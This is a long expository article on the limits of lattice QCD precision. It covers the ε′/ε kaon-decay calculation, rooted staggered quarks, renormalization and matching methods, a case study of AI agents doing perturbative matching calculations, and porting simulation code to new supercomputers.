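A₀ is much harder to calculate. The isospin-0 pair of pions has the same quantum numbers as empty space, so in the simulation the pions can vanish and reappear. The resulting noise does not fade with time, while the signal does. Bai and colleagues halved the noise by creating the two pions four time steps apart, and halved it again by spreading each pion's source over a region shaped like a hydrogen atom's ground state. By the 1/√N rule, a fourfold reduction in noise has the same effect as taking 16 times as many samples.

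Here a larger machine could have replaced the noise reduction, which saved machine time but did not make an otherwise impossible calculation possible. Generating each configuration and measuring on it took about 44 hours on half a rack of IBM's Blue Gene/Q, so all 216 took about 200 rack-days. Sixteen times as many would have taken almost nine years on one rack, but only about two months on 50 racks.

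### A mismatch that more data made worse

Bai and colleagues published the first full result in 2015. They found ε′/ε = (1.38 ± 5.15 ± 4.59) × 10⁻⁴, which was 2.1 standard deviations below experiment and attracted attention as a possible sign of new physics. But the phase shift for isospin-0 pions in the same calculation was also off. It came out at 23.8 ± 4.9 degrees, with a further systematic error of 1.2, while theorists expected about 39 degrees based on scattering experiments and general principles.

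The phase shift mattered because it depends on the pions' energy in the box, which the calculation of A₀ used directly. Bai and colleagues ended their abstract by saying that the test could be made more accurate "with increasing computer capability". In line with this, the collaboration first responded to the mismatch by increasing the sample from 216 configurations to 1,438. The error on the phase shift fell by half, to 2.5 degrees, but the value moved further from the prediction, to 19.1 degrees.

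The most likely explanation was a second two-pion state with an energy close to the lowest one. When two energies are that close, a correlator built from a single operator can look like one exponential until noise hides the signal. The data had seemed stable because the result barely changed when the analysts fitted a different time range or allowed for a second state.

They solved the problem by adding operators. The original one created two pions moving back to back. The collaboration added another that created faster pions, and a third that created a quark and antiquark of the same flavor without any pion structure. All three produce the same set of states but in different proportions, so the correlators between every pair of them form a 3 × 3 matrix:

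Cᵢⱼ(t) = z₀ᵢz₀ⱼ exp(−E₀t) + z₁ᵢz₁ⱼ exp(−E₁t) + …

Here z₀ᵢ and z₁ᵢ measure how strongly operator i produces the two lowest states. Fitting the whole matrix at once separates states that are hard to distinguish with a single correlator. In *Direct CP violation and the ΔI=1/2 rule in K→ππ decay*, Abbott, Blum and colleagues (2020) obtained a phase shift of 32.3 ± 1.0 degrees, with a systematic error of 1.8 degrees. The prediction at that energy was 35.9 degrees. They used 741 configurations, about half as many as the failed attempt. Kelly (2020), in a talk with the same title, called the method "far more powerful" than adding statistics alone.

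A much larger machine could in principle have reached the same answer with one operator, by following the signal to later times, where the second state has died away. In the 2015 data, leaving out the earliest time step in the fit for A₀ raised the statistical error by 40 percent, and making up for that would take about twice as many configurations. If every further step requires another doubling, five more steps need 32 times the machine time. The collaboration would also have had to know that it needed to look later. The simulation data did not show this, and the clue came from the comparison with scattering theory.

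The 2015 paper had put the error from unwanted states at no more than 5 percent, which the new fits showed was far too low. Im A₀ went from −1.90 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV to −6.98 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV, and this changed ε′ drastically because ε′ depends on the difference between the two terms in the bracket. The first term is about −4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The second was about −5.7 × 10⁻⁵ in 2015, so the two nearly canceled and ε′ came out close to zero. In 2020 the second term was about −21 × 10⁻⁵.

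| Year | Quantity | Configurations | Lattice result | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Re A₂, in 10⁻⁸ GeV | 63 | 1.436 ± 0.063 ± 0.258 | 1.479 ± 0.004 |
| 2015 | ε′/ε, in 10⁻⁴ | 216 | 1.38 ± 5.15 ± 4.59 | 16.6 ± 2.3 |
| 2020 | ε′/ε, in 10⁻⁴ | 741 | 21.7 ± 2.6 ± 6.2 ± 5.0 | 16.6 ± 2.3 |

The 2020 result agrees with experiment. Its third error, 5.0, allows for electromagnetism and the difference between the up and down quark masses, which the 2015 error budget left out. As a result, the total error grew from about 6.9 to about 8.4 even though the result became far more trustworthy, so the size of the error bar alone does not show the progress made in those five years.

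The collaboration also left out the 2015 configurations. After publication, its members had found a mistake in the program's random number generation that produced correlations between distant grid points. The effect was a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the statistical errors, but they generated new configurations anyway.

The calculation also explained why kaons decay into the isospin-0 combination about 450 times as often as into the isospin-2 combination, a question physicists had worked on since the 1950s. In the 2020 calculation, the two amplitudes differ by a factor of 19.9, with a total uncertainty of about 5. The measured factor is 22.45. Kelly's review traces much of the effect to two large contributions to A₂ that nearly cancel, although a common rule of thumb had predicted that they would add.

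### What the collaboration says it took

*Discovering new physics in rare kaon decays* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as "the fruit of a more than 25-year effort" that depended on advances in method. The advances it names are domain-wall quarks, the treatment of two pions in a finite box, and a technique for converting grid operators into standard ones, all of which are theoretical inventions. Theorists naturally stress theory, but these physicists also had good reason to mention machines, because they were applying for computer time.

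Computing time may also have held the calculation back. By their figures, the 2020 result required about 1.5 exaflop-hours, or an hour and a half on a machine sustaining one exaflop. A machine sustaining one teraflop would have needed about 170 years. QCDOC, which the collaboration was using in 2006 and which Soni rates at about 10 teraflops, would have needed at least 17 years.

This suggests that the constraint changed over time. Before Lellouch and Lüscher's work, no machine could have done the calculation properly. By 2004 the main ideas existed (the finite-volume relation, domain-wall quarks and the proposal for G-parity boundary conditions), but the first result took until 2015 because the calculation still needed faster computers and people to write the new code. That result was wrong because the calculation needed two more operators. Few people could do this work. Soni counted nine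 doctoral theses on the project in a third of a century, and thought it would be good for other lattice physicists to take it up.

### Where the calculation stands

Soni expected faster hardware to cut the errors significantly within one to three years, and expected a total error of roughly 10 percent, excluding electromagnetic effects, in about five. Five years later, the error excluding those effects was about 31 percent. In 2022, Blum and colleagues thought it not unreasonable to hope for an error below 30 percent in five years and below 10 percent in ten.

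As of July 2026, the lattice uncertainties were too large for definite conclusions, according to *Prospects for K_L→π⁰νν̄, K_S→μ⁺μ⁻, K_L→π⁰ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ and ε′/ε* (Blanke, Buras and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a rival analytic approach, Dual QCD, which puts the Standard Model's prediction for ε′/ε at no more than half the measured value. If that is right, the experiments of the 1990s have already found new physics, and only a more precise lattice result can confirm it.

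The newest lattice results come from a second method that uses ordinary boundary conditions. With enough operators, physicists can now pick out the excited two-pion state that they invented G-parity boundary conditions to avoid. *ΔI=1/2 process of K→ππ decay on multiple ensembles with periodic boundary conditions* (Tomii, 2025) reports a preliminary value of (17.5 ± 6.8 ± 4.9 ± 5.0) × 10⁻⁴. This result uses two fairly coarse grids, with spacings of about 0.2 and 0.14 femtometers, and is the first to include an extrapolation to zero spacing. Combining five operators into three better ones before the final analysis improved the statistical precision by about 20 percent, which is equivalent to using roughly 50 percent more configurations. The method's larger benefit is that the collaboration can use domain-wall ensembles it already has, with spacings down to about 0.07 femtometers, whereas the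 G-parity method needs special ones.

The error budget also allows a rough comparison of what more computing and better theory could achieve. According to figures Tomii (2024) presented at that year's lattice conference, the systematic errors on Im A₀ in the 2020 calculation came to 21 percent. Grid spacing contributed 12 percent and the size of the box 7 percent, and more machine time would reduce both. Another 12 percent came from the perturbative calculation of the weak operators' coefficients. If unlimited computing removed the statistical, spacing and box errors entirely, the total error on ε′/ε would fall from about 8.4 to about 7. Removing only the error from electromagnetism and quark mass differences would bring it to about 6.7.

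The isospin-breaking correction to ε′ was out of reach until recently. A photon can travel alongside the two pions, and theorists have no established way to treat such three-particle states in a box. G-parity boundary conditions also do not conserve electric charge, so they rule out including electromagnetism. In *Isospin breaking corrections to a lattice QCD calculation of ε′*, Christ and Lundstrum (2026) estimate that low-energy photons, which cause the difficulty, contribute only about 0.5 percent, while the whole correction may be as large as 25 percent. The collaboration can therefore leave these photons out and calculate the rest. The argument took almost no computing, and it makes feasible a calculation that a bigger machine alone would not have made possible.

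Reducing the grid-spacing error depends more on machine time. Blum and colleagues estimated that G-parity ensembles with spacings from about 0.09 to 0.05 femtometers would take 7, 23 and 120 exaflop-hours. A calculation that also includes charm quarks would take 50, 240 and 1,500 on three grids, the last a thousand times the computing behind the 2020 result. They saw no fundamental difficulty in the charm calculation, only a lack of resources, though the finest G-parity ensemble would also need techniques that were still unproven. Some of the accompanying theory is getting easier. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, used AI agents to calculate conversion factors for the kaon operators with four quark flavors.

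### Simulating first and justifying later

MILC worked in the opposite order. It ran large simulations with staggered quarks before anyone had shown that its way of removing their surplus copies leads to real QCD. At zero spacing the four copies, which physicists call tastes, are identical, and the factor that represents their quark loops is the fourth power of the factor for a single quark. So MILC took the fourth root:

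[det D(staggered)]^(1/4) → det D(one quark) as a → 0

where det D is the determinant of the matrix of quark equations. At any nonzero spacing the four copies differ slightly, so the determinant is not an exact fourth power. The rooted theory is then nonlocal, which means that distant points can influence each other directly in a way that no ordinary quantum field theory allows. The standard argument that a grid theory approaches QCD as the spacing shrinks assumes that it is local.

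By the time DeTar and Gottlieb announced in 2004 that lattice QCD had come of age, MILC's ensembles were already widely used. The argument over the root was most intense in the years that followed. Michael Creutz, a theorist at Brookhaven, argued that rooting was wrong in principle. The four copies do not all have the same handedness, so taking the root averages over quarks that respond differently to a chiral rotation. Creutz concluded that the rooted theory depends on the quark masses in the wrong way. Even if the problem disappeared at zero grid spacing, he expected large grid errors for particles such as the η′ meson, whose mass depends on quark loops.

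Bernard, Golterman and Yigal Shamir, who defended rooting, showed in 2006 that the rooted theory is nonlocal at nonzero spacing, as critics had said, but argued that the nonlocality vanishes as the spacing goes to zero. Shamir supplied the main argument. If one repeatedly averages the fields over larger blocks, starting from an ever finer grid, the differences between the copies shrink as a power of the original spacing. This leaves a theory of four identical copies, whose fourth root is harmless. The argument relies on plausible but unproven assumptions about how the theory behaves under this averaging. Stephen Sharpe reviewed the evidence at the 2006 lattice conference and concluded that the limit was probably right. He still called rooted quarks "ugly", because analyzing the data required a complicated effective theory and physicists had to take the spacing to zero before the quark mass.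 Andreas Kronfeld reviewed the question at the next year's conference and answered Creutz's objections in detail.

Some of the evidence came from fairly small computations. Physicists could check on modest grids that the low eigenvalues of the staggered matrix form groups of four as the spacing shrinks, as they should if the copies become identical. In 2011 Kronfeld and three colleagues derived the conditions under which staggered quarks would reproduce the feature that Creutz said they must get wrong, and found that realistic gluon fields met those conditions.

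Larger machines alone could not have settled the question, because results from finer staggered grids could have converged smoothly to the wrong theory. More computing could help by allowing a comparison with a formulation that nobody doubted, such as domain-wall quarks, but that check had to wait until other collaborations reached similar precision at the real quark masses. Creutz was not persuaded, and there is still no complete proof. But most lattice physicists now accept the method, and the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group combines rooted staggered results with those from other kinds of quark.

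## Renormalization and matching calculations as a limit on precision

Physicists must renormalize most of the numbers they compute on a grid before comparing them with experiment. Quarks constantly emit and reabsorb gluons of every momentum, but a grid with spacing *a* leaves out momenta above about π/*a*, so the same operator gives a different number on a finer grid.

Theorists who work without a grid have to tame the same fluctuations in another way. Their usual choice is a scheme called MS-bar (short for modified minimal subtraction). They do the calculation in slightly fewer than four dimensions, 4 − 2ε, where infinities appear as terms such as 1/ε, called poles. They then drop the poles along with a fixed constant. No computer can simulate a grid in 3.99 dimensions, so someone has to work out how the two conventions are related. For a weak decay, the pieces fit together as

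A = Σ Cᵢ(μ) Zᵢⱼ(μ, a) Mⱼ(a)

Here Mⱼ is the lattice result for operator j. Cᵢ is a Wilson coefficient, which contains the high-energy physics and which theorists calculate in MS-bar. The matching factor Z is a matrix because the operators mix in the conversion to MS-bar, and for the kaon decay it is 7 × 7. The energy scale μ is a free choice because the dependence of C on μ cancels that of Z, but the cancellation is only approximate because physicists know C and Z only approximately.

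### Letting the computer do part of the conversion

For a few operators, a symmetry fixes the matching factor, as it does for decay constants with HISQ quarks. For most others, physicists at first relied on lattice perturbation theory. They drew the diagrams for gluon emission, evaluated them with the grid's own rules, and wrote the factor as a series in the strength of the strong force:

Z = 1 + c₁α + c₂α² + …

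The rules depend on how the programmer put quarks and gluons on the grid, so theorists have to redo the calculation whenever the formulation changes. Martinelli, Pittori and colleagues (1994) noted in *A General Method for Non-Perturbative Renormalization of Lattice Operators* that results from the series generally disagreed significantly with direct measurements where both were available. Rearranging the series helped, but the unknown higher terms were still an important source of error.

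Their alternative, which they published in a journal in 1995, is now called RI/MOM (for regularization-independent momentum scheme). The computer first fixes a gauge, a convention for describing the gluon field, because otherwise the averages over single quarks would be zero. It then sends quarks with a large momentum p through the operator and strips off the parts that describe the quarks' travel to and from it. The remainder, Γ, measures what the operator does to a quark, including all the gluon effects. The physicist chooses Z so that the converted operator acts as it would if there were no gluons:

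Z(μ) × Γ(p) / Z_q = 1 at p² = μ²

where Z_q corrects the normalization of the quark field. This condition does not mention the grid, so a theorist can impose the same condition in continuous space and calculate how the RI/MOM operator relates to the MS-bar one. That last step is still a series in α. When theorists know only its first-order term, the leftover error is of order α².

With RI/MOM, the computer therefore takes over the part of the work that depends on the grid. Theorists still do the continuum calculation, but it is the same for every group using the same scheme, so one calculation can serve many collaborations and save a good deal of labor.

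The method works only if μ lies in a window. μ must be far above the energy at which the strong force becomes strong, or the series fails, and far below 1/a, or the grid distorts the quarks. Martinelli and colleagues tested the method for two-quark operators on a grid of 16³ × 32 points and found that the window seemed to exist. They warned that without a window no other method could give an accurate conversion either. Physicists later adopted a version called RI/SMOM because its series converges better. In RI/SMOM, the momenta of the incoming quark, the outgoing quark and the operator are all equally large.

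### Why more configurations do not help

Truncation error is the uncertainty left when a theorist calculates a matching factor from only the first few terms of a series. The analyst multiplies the average over all configurations by this factor, so if the factor is 3 percent too large, the result is too, however many configurations went into the average. In a calculation with a statistical error of 4 percent and a truncation error of 3 percent, averaging more configurations would reduce only the statistical error.

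| Configurations | Statistical error | Truncation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 times as many | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 16 times as many | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 times as many | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.03% |

Fourfold computing removes more than a quarter of the total error here, and the next twenty-fivefold increase removes about half a percentage point.

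Physicists can reduce the truncation error by calculating the next term or by converting at a higher energy, where α is smaller. *Two-loop RI/SMOM-MS-bar matching factors for the renormalization of bi-local operators* (Lundstrum, 2026) lists α as 0.38 at 1.32 GeV and 0.27 at 2.64 GeV, so doubling the energy halves α². To stay inside the window, though, physicists would need a grid with half the spacing, which takes 16 times as many points to fill the same box. Calculating the next term takes a theorist's time but hardly any computing, and at 2.64 GeV it would change the leftover error from order α² to order α³, which is about four times smaller if the coefficients are of similar size.

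Estimating a truncation error takes some judgment, because nobody knows the missing terms. One common test is to convert the same data to MS-bar through two different versions of RI/SMOM. The two results would agree if theorists knew the whole series, so the gap between them indicates roughly how large the missing terms are.

### The kaon decay

Bai and colleagues used this test in 2015 for the decay of a kaon into two pions, a calculation that had taken decades to set up. They converted their operators with a first-order series at 1.53 GeV, and could not go much higher because their grid had 1/a = 1.38 GeV. The conversion was their largest source of systematic error. Abbott and colleagues had reduced this error to 4 percent by 2020.

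| Systematic error | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the operators | 15% | 4% |
| Wilson coefficients | 12% | 12% |
| Grid spacing | 12% | 12% |
| Conversion from the box to open space | 11% | 1.5% |
| Other effects of the box size | 7% | 7% |
| Unwanted states | up to 5% | negligible |
| Kaon and pions with unequal energies | up to 3% | 5% |
| Measured inputs, such as quark masses | 5% | 6% |
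| An omitted operator | within the 15% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 21% |

The 2020 column is for the imaginary part of A₀, which determines ε′. The 15 percent included truncation error, grid effects and the effect of a few operators that the collaboration had left out.

The larger sample of 2020 did not reduce the conversion error. A technique called step-scaling did. On a coarse grid, physicists can determine the RI/SMOM factor only at a low energy, μ₁. On a finer grid they can determine it at both μ₁ and a higher energy, μ₂, and so find how it changes between them:

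Z_coarse(μ₂) = [Z_fine(μ₂) / Z_fine(μ₁)] × Z_coarse(μ₁)

(The Zs are matrices, so the division means multiplying by an inverse.) The collaboration used this to move the conversion from 1.53 to 4.01 GeV. Between 1.33 and 4.01 GeV, α² falls by about a factor of three. One entry of the conversion matrix, which had differed by 40 percent between the two RI/SMOM routes in 2015, differed by 5 ± 4 percent at 4.01 GeV.

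Step-scaling needs a fine ensemble, but it doesn't have to be good enough for calculating the decay itself. The collaboration used one it had already made for other work, with ordinary boundary conditions and quarks heavy enough to give a pion of 370 MeV. Neither feature matters much for quarks with momenta of several GeV. The collaboration thus avoided a higher-order calculation by using a better method and a modest amount of computing. Random noise in the new factors then became large enough to hide any remaining mismatch, so more samples would now help to show how large the conversion error is.

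Abbott and colleagues repeated the 2015 type of fit on the new data and then raised only the conversion scale. This moved ε′/ε from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, a change similar in size to the statistical error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ on each value. Including the additional operators changed ε′/ε much more.

The error from the Wilson coefficients remained at 12 percent, and step-scaling cannot reduce it. The simulation contains up, down and strange quarks but no charm quarks, so theorists have to remove the charm quark from the theory by calculation near its mass of about 1.3 GeV, where the perturbative series converges slowly. Abbott and colleagues compared the lowest-order coefficients with the next order and found a difference of 8 to 16 percent, depending on the energy at which they fixed α, so they chose 12 percent as a middle value.

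Extra sampling could have reduced the error on the imaginary part of A₀ only slightly. In 2020 the statistical error was about 9 percent and the systematic error about 21 percent, for a total of 22.5 percent. Unlimited configurations would have reduced the total to 20.7 percent, while perfect Wilson coefficients would have reduced it to about 19 percent with no new configurations.

Blum and colleagues described three ways to reduce this error. Theorists could calculate the coefficients to the next order, and in 2022 such a calculation seemed nearly complete. Physicists could also relate the theories with and without charm quarks by simulating both in a small box, where they would not need light pions. Or they could replace some of the theorists' work with machine time by including charm quarks in the whole decay calculation. That would take up to a thousand times the computing of the 2020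 result, and it would still require new matching factors for a theory with four kinds of quark.

First-order conversions are still common. *Emerging understanding of the rare kaon decay K⁺→π⁺ℓ⁺ℓ⁻ from lattice QCD* (November 2026) uses step-scaling followed by a first-order conversion to MS-bar, and estimates the error from the differences among three RI/SMOM schemes.

### B mesons with slow bottom quarks

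The bottom quark creates a different problem because it is so heavy. On grids with spacings of 0.09 to 0.15 femtometers, its mass is 1.9 to 3.3 in grid units, and the usual quark equations fail when this number is well above 1. HPQCD's early solution was non-relativistic QCD (NRQCD). Because a bottom quark moves slowly inside a B meson, NRQCD can replace its equation with an expansion in powers of 1/m, where m is the quark's mass. The rest mass then drops out of the simulation, so fairly coarse grids become usable.

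NRQCD is not the same theory as QCD, so theorists have to calculate how its operators correspond to the real ones. Dowdall, Davies and colleagues (2013), in *B-meson decay constants from improved lattice NRQCD*, used

⟨A₀⟩ = (1 + αz₀) × [⟨J₀⟩ + (1 + αz₁)⟨J₁⟩ + αz₂⟨J₂⟩]

where ⟨A₀⟩ gives the decay constant. J₀ is the main NRQCD operator, and J₁ and J₂ are corrections of about 10 percent that come from the quark's motion. The z's are first-order coefficients, which three theorists had published in *Matching lattice and continuum axial-vector and vector currents* (2012). That paper describes perturbative matching as generally the dominant source of error in decay constants.

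The main first-order coefficient, z₀, was between −0.007 and 0.024. With α near 0.3, it changed the result by less than 1 percent. Its small size could have been luck, so Dowdall and colleagues allowed the second-order coefficient to be as large as 0.2, ten times the typical first-order one. This gave an uncertainty of about 1.8 percent (0.2 × 0.3²) before the fit to the data and 1.4 percent after it.

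Matching was the largest error in the B-meson decay constant, at 1.4 percent. Statistics and the uncertainty in the lattice spacing together contributed 1.1 percent, missing relativistic corrections 1.0 percent and the dependence on grid spacing 0.7 percent. These rounded errors combine in quadrature to 2.2 percent, and the published total is 2.1 percent. Unlimited computing at the same spacings could have removed at most the 1.1 percent, leaving a total error of 1.9 percent, while a perfect matching factor would have left 1.6 percent. Theorists' labor therefore limited the precision of this result slightly more than computing did.

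Some quantities largely avoid the problem. The matching factor is nearly the same for the B meson and the Bₛ meson, which contains a strange quark instead of an up or down quark, so it almost cancels in the ratio of their decay constants. Dowdall and colleagues calculated that ratio with an error of only 0.6 percent.

### Replacing the calculation with finer grids

HPQCD had already found another approach. Its HISQ formulation needs no matching factor for decay constants, but it works only if the quark's mass is below about 1 in grid units. McNeile, Davies and colleagues (2011), in *High-Precision f_Bₛ and HQET from Relativistic Lattice QCD*, therefore simulated a series of fictitious heavy quarks, from below the charm quark's mass to just below the bottom quark's. They used ensembles at five grid spacings, the finest 0.044 femtometers. On each ensemble they kept the quark mass below 1 in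 grid units, so the finer grids reached heavier quarks. They then fitted how the decay constant depends on the quark mass and the spacing, and extrapolated to the real bottom quark at zero spacing. Physicists call this method "heavy-HISQ".

The heavy-HISQ calculation gave a Bₛ decay constant of 225 ± 4 MeV, compared with 231 ± 15 MeV from HPQCD's best earlier NRQCD calculation. The 2013 NRQCD calculation, which used better ensembles and a better formulation, came close to the heavy-HISQ precision.

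| Bₛ decay constant | NRQCD (Dowdall and colleagues) | Heavy-HISQ (McNeile and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 224 ± 5 MeV | 225 ± 4 MeV |
| Operator matching | 1.4% | none |
| Missing relativistic corrections | 1.0% | none |
| Statistics | 1.1%, including the lattice scale | 1.3% |
| Lattice scale | included above | 0.7% |
| Extrapolation in quark mass | none | 0.8% |
| Extrapolation to zero spacing | 0.7% | 0.6% |
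| Total | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Finest spacing | about 0.09 fm | 0.044 fm |
| Points in the largest grid | 25 million | 50 million |

The total errors are similar, but more computing would have reduced them by different amounts. Statistics was the largest error in the heavy-HISQ calculation. Based on its published error entries, four times as many samples would have lowered the total from 1.8 to about 1.4 percent, and further ensembles would have reduced the extrapolation errors too. More computing would not have reduced the matching error in the NRQCD calculation.

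The grids in the table understate how much more computing heavy-HISQ needs, because McNeile and colleagues chose a case that suits it. The Bₛ meson contains no up or down quark, so they could use ensembles whose light quarks were several times too heavy, in a box of only about 2.8 femtometers. For the B meson, which does contain a light quark, they called a direct calculation "quite expensive". Halving the lattice spacing of the 2013 calculation while keeping the same box size would take 16 times as many points, and computing each propagator would also take more steps.

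In 2011, McNeile and colleagues instead proposed taking the Bₛ decay constant from heavy-HISQ and the ratio of the B and Bₛ decay constants from NRQCD, since the matching error cancels in the ratio. Dowdall and colleagues followed this approach in 2013 when they combined their results with others, and obtained a B⁺ decay constant of 185 ± 3 MeV. Physicists avoided both the second-order calculation and the large simulation by noticing which quantities each method could calculate well.

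Machine time still limited direct calculations. *Matching lattice and continuum four-fermion operators* (2014) called relativistic bottom quarks "prohibitively expensive" for the B meson containing a down quark. It gave first-order NRQCD factors for the mixing of B mesons with their antiparticles, and estimated that the missing second-order terms would leave an error of a few percent. Three years later Bazavov and colleagues avoided NRQCD and used grids with up to about 34 times as many points as the largest in the 2013 calculation.

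Machine time therefore replaced a difficult piece of theory, but not all of the labor. People first had to invent HISQ, and the method moved some of the judgment from matching to fitting. McNeile and colleagues fitted 17 measurements using a formula with 256 adjustable coefficients. This worked only because they assumed in advance that each coefficient was of ordinary size, and they checked that doubling the number of terms made almost no difference. *Phenomenology with Lattice NRQCD b Quarks* (2015) points out that the two methods agree although their errors come from completely different sources, which is an independent reason to trust both.

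Removing the matching step has also helped with other decays. *Lattice QCD form factor for Bₛ→Dₛ\*lν at zero recoil* (2019) describes the error from missing higher-order terms as "not easily reduced" and uses heavy-HISQ to avoid it. For the decay of a B meson into lighter mesons, *Toward accurate form factors for B-to-light meson decay from lattice QCD* (2020) reports an error of 8 percent at the most important point, half that of an earlier NRQCD calculation. Matching had contributed only 3 percent to the older error, and most of the rest came from extrapolating over a wide range of energies on coarse grids. So part of the gain from finer grids was unrelated to matching.

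### Three matching calculations with AI agents

If theorists' time limits matching, an AI system that does these calculations should ease that limit. Lundstrum, a physicist at Columbia University, tested this in a paper for the 2026 lattice conference, using Anthropic's models Claude Opus and Claude Fable as agents to calculate three sets of factors that convert RI operators to MS-bar.

| Calculation | Order | Purpose |
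|---|---|---|
| Four-quark kaon operators, with charm included | One loop | Kaon decays simulated with charm quarks |
| Pairs of weak operators in kaon mixing | Two loops | The long-distance part of ε |
| Operators for neutrinoless double beta decay | One loop | Interpreting searches for this hypothetical nuclear decay |

A loop is a closed path in a diagram, and each additional loop makes the integrals much harder. In the kaon-mixing calculation, even the lowest-order diagram contains a loop, so the first correction in α requires two-loop diagrams.

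Lundstrum broke each calculation into short pieces of Mathematica code that a person could check separately. The kaon operators required only 12 diagrams, which Lundstrum drew by hand, labeled and gave to the agent as images. The agent listed all the integrals, and an established program, FeynCalc, evaluated them. The agent then combined the integrals with the matrices describing the quarks' spins, wrote code to reduce the many resulting combinations to a standard set, and worked out the factors from the quarks' colors (their strong-force charges). Lundstrum did several of the reductions with pen and paper and required the agent to reproduce them. Once a piece worked, the agent could apply it to hundreds of diagrams with little further human effort.

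Lundstrum then checked the whole result in several ways. One check used the gauge parameter, ξ, which sets the convention for describing gluons and so cannot affect physical answers. Lundstrum left ξ as a symbol throughout, and the poles in 1/ε had to be free of ξ once the quark field's normalization was corrected for. The poles also had to have a particular structure. For instance, terms containing the quarks' external momenta could not have poles. Finally, the values of the poles had to match published values from other theorists.

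Each of these checks found problems. The agent had used four-dimensional rules for the spin matrices in some places and rules for 4 − 2ε dimensions in others. It had treated γ₅, the matrix that separates left-handed from right-handed quarks, inconsistently. It had also reordered the quarks too early, using identities that hold exactly only in four dimensions. Such mistakes look negligible because an error proportional to ε vanishes as ε goes to zero, but if it multiplies a 1/ε pole, it leaves a finite error in the result. Lundstrum attributes the mistakes to assumptions the agent made when the instructions were not strict enough, and found that it made very few of the algebraic and typing errors that people make.

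A collaborator had done the same calculation without Claude. After the checks passed, the two sets of results agreed completely at the first comparison. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper because it tested the finite numbers that lattice physicists use as well as the poles.

### The two-loop calculation

The kaon-mixing calculation filled a gap in the theory needed to calculate ε. Most of ε comes from very short distances, but about 5 percent comes from two weak interactions that take place some distance apart, and physicists can calculate that part reliably only on a lattice. According to Lundstrum, these lattice calculations had suffered because the matching factors were not fully known at first order in α. RBC/UKQCD was already running a simulation with physical quark masses, so the missing piece was theoretical.

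The agent wrote all of the code, while Lundstrum supervised closely and dictated the strategy. For the second set of diagrams, Lundstrum switched from drawings to a program that lists every diagram, and the two methods agreed. Other existing programs reduced the integrals to a small set and numerically evaluated those without a known formula. Much of the agent's work was passing the output of one program to the next, which Lundstrum found it did very well.

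Theory tightly constrains two-loop calculations. The 1/ε² poles follow from the one-loop results, and certain mixed terms have to cancel. The calculation passed both tests, and its remaining poles matched published values. Another check showed that the agent had used two notations for the charm quark's mass in different sets of diagrams. To test the finite parts, Lundstrum set the external momenta to zero, where other theorists had published the answer, and reproduced it exactly. No published answer existed at nonzero momentum, so Lundstrum increased the charm quark's mass in the formulas and confirmed that the result approached the zero-momentum case, as it should.

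Many entries of the new correction are as large as the lowest-order terms. In one, a lowest-order value of 2.86 receives a correction of −3.22. But in the physical answer the entries are multiplied by Wilson coefficients of opposite sign, and their contributions largely cancel. At the scales lattice physicists typically use, Lundstrum gives corrections of −13 and +17 percent to the lowest-order matching term. With an unfavorable choice of scales the correction reaches 241 percent, which could make the series useless.

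### What took hours and what Lundstrum still supplied

Lundstrum started a fresh agent for the double-beta-decay operators and gave it the instructions and code from the first kaon calculation. The diagrams were a subset of the ones in that calculation, and only the spin structures differed. The poles agreed with published values on the first attempt. The work took a few hours, from identifying the operators to checking the results. Agreement on the poles does not guarantee that the finite parts are correct, but the code that produced them had already passed the comparison with the collaborator.

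Lundstrum's contribution was mostly knowledge of what could go wrong. Lundstrum chose the problems, the schemes and the order of the steps, drew the diagrams, did reference calculations by hand, and decided which checks would be convincing. The agent kept writing its own routines where tested programs existed, so Lundstrum had to remind it regularly to look for those first. Lundstrum also found Claude Fable 5.1 useful for clearing up confusions while learning how to do the two-loop calculation.

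The papers describe one user's experience and do not compare the time the two kaon calculations took with the time they would have taken without AI. Finishing in a few hours also depended on earlier work instructing and correcting an agent. Still, much of the gain comes from reusing that work, because a collaboration needs similar factors for many operators. Lundstrum concludes that one- and two-loop calculations are now "very accessible" to the average lattice physicist and expects the approach to extend to higher orders.

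This kind of calculation suits AI agents unusually well because it has many internal consistency checks and mature software for the hardest steps. Lundstrum's three cases were also all in continuous space, whereas a second-order matching factor for NRQCD would need diagrams calculated with the lattice's own Feynman rules, which the papers do not attempt.

Making matching calculations easier will reduce some errors sooner than others. The two-loop factors for kaon mixing can be used immediately in a simulation already under way, but the factors for kaon decay with charm quarks cannot be used until there are simulations that include charm, which need far more machine time than the 2020 result did.

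## Writing and porting the simulation programs

All large lattice calculations, including simulations with charm quarks, need programs that run well on current supercomputers, whose design changes every few years. Until someone ports an old program (rewrites it for the new processors), it may run at only a small fraction of their speed or not run at all.

### Why an old program runs slowly on a new machine

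Most of a simulation's running time goes into repeatedly applying the quark equations at every grid point. For each point, with Wilson quarks, the processor reads the quark field at the eight neighboring points and the gluon matrices on the eight links to them, does 1,320 arithmetic operations and writes the result. By Boyle and colleagues' count, this moves 1,440 bytes per point in single precision, and therefore twice as many in double precision. The processor can compute only as fast as memory supplies these numbers, and memory speed has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

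The table uses their figures for four supercomputers, each made up of thousands of separate computers called nodes. The last column is a rough estimate for double-precision Wilson quarks, assuming the processor fetches every number from main memory each time it is needed.

| Machine | Year | Operations per byte read from memory | Operations per byte exchanged with other nodes | Share of peak speed within reach |
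|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | 2004 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 45% |
| Titan | 2012 | 5.8 | 150 | 8% |
| Summit | 2018 | 7.8 | 840 | 6% |
| Frontier | 2022 | 14.2 | 906 | 3% |

Programmers can do better than the last column by keeping numbers in cache (the small, fast memory on the chip itself) and by compressing them. Both depend on how the program arranges its data. A processor fetches memory in blocks, called cache lines, of 32 to 512 bytes. Gottlieb (2013) recalls in *Software Developments for Lattice QCD Calculations on Heterogenous Machines* that the MILC program originally stored all the data for each grid point together. A routine that needed only the gluon matrices therefore also fetched parts of the other fields, and the waste grew as cache lines got wider. To avoid this, programmers have to store each field separately and change the routines that use it.

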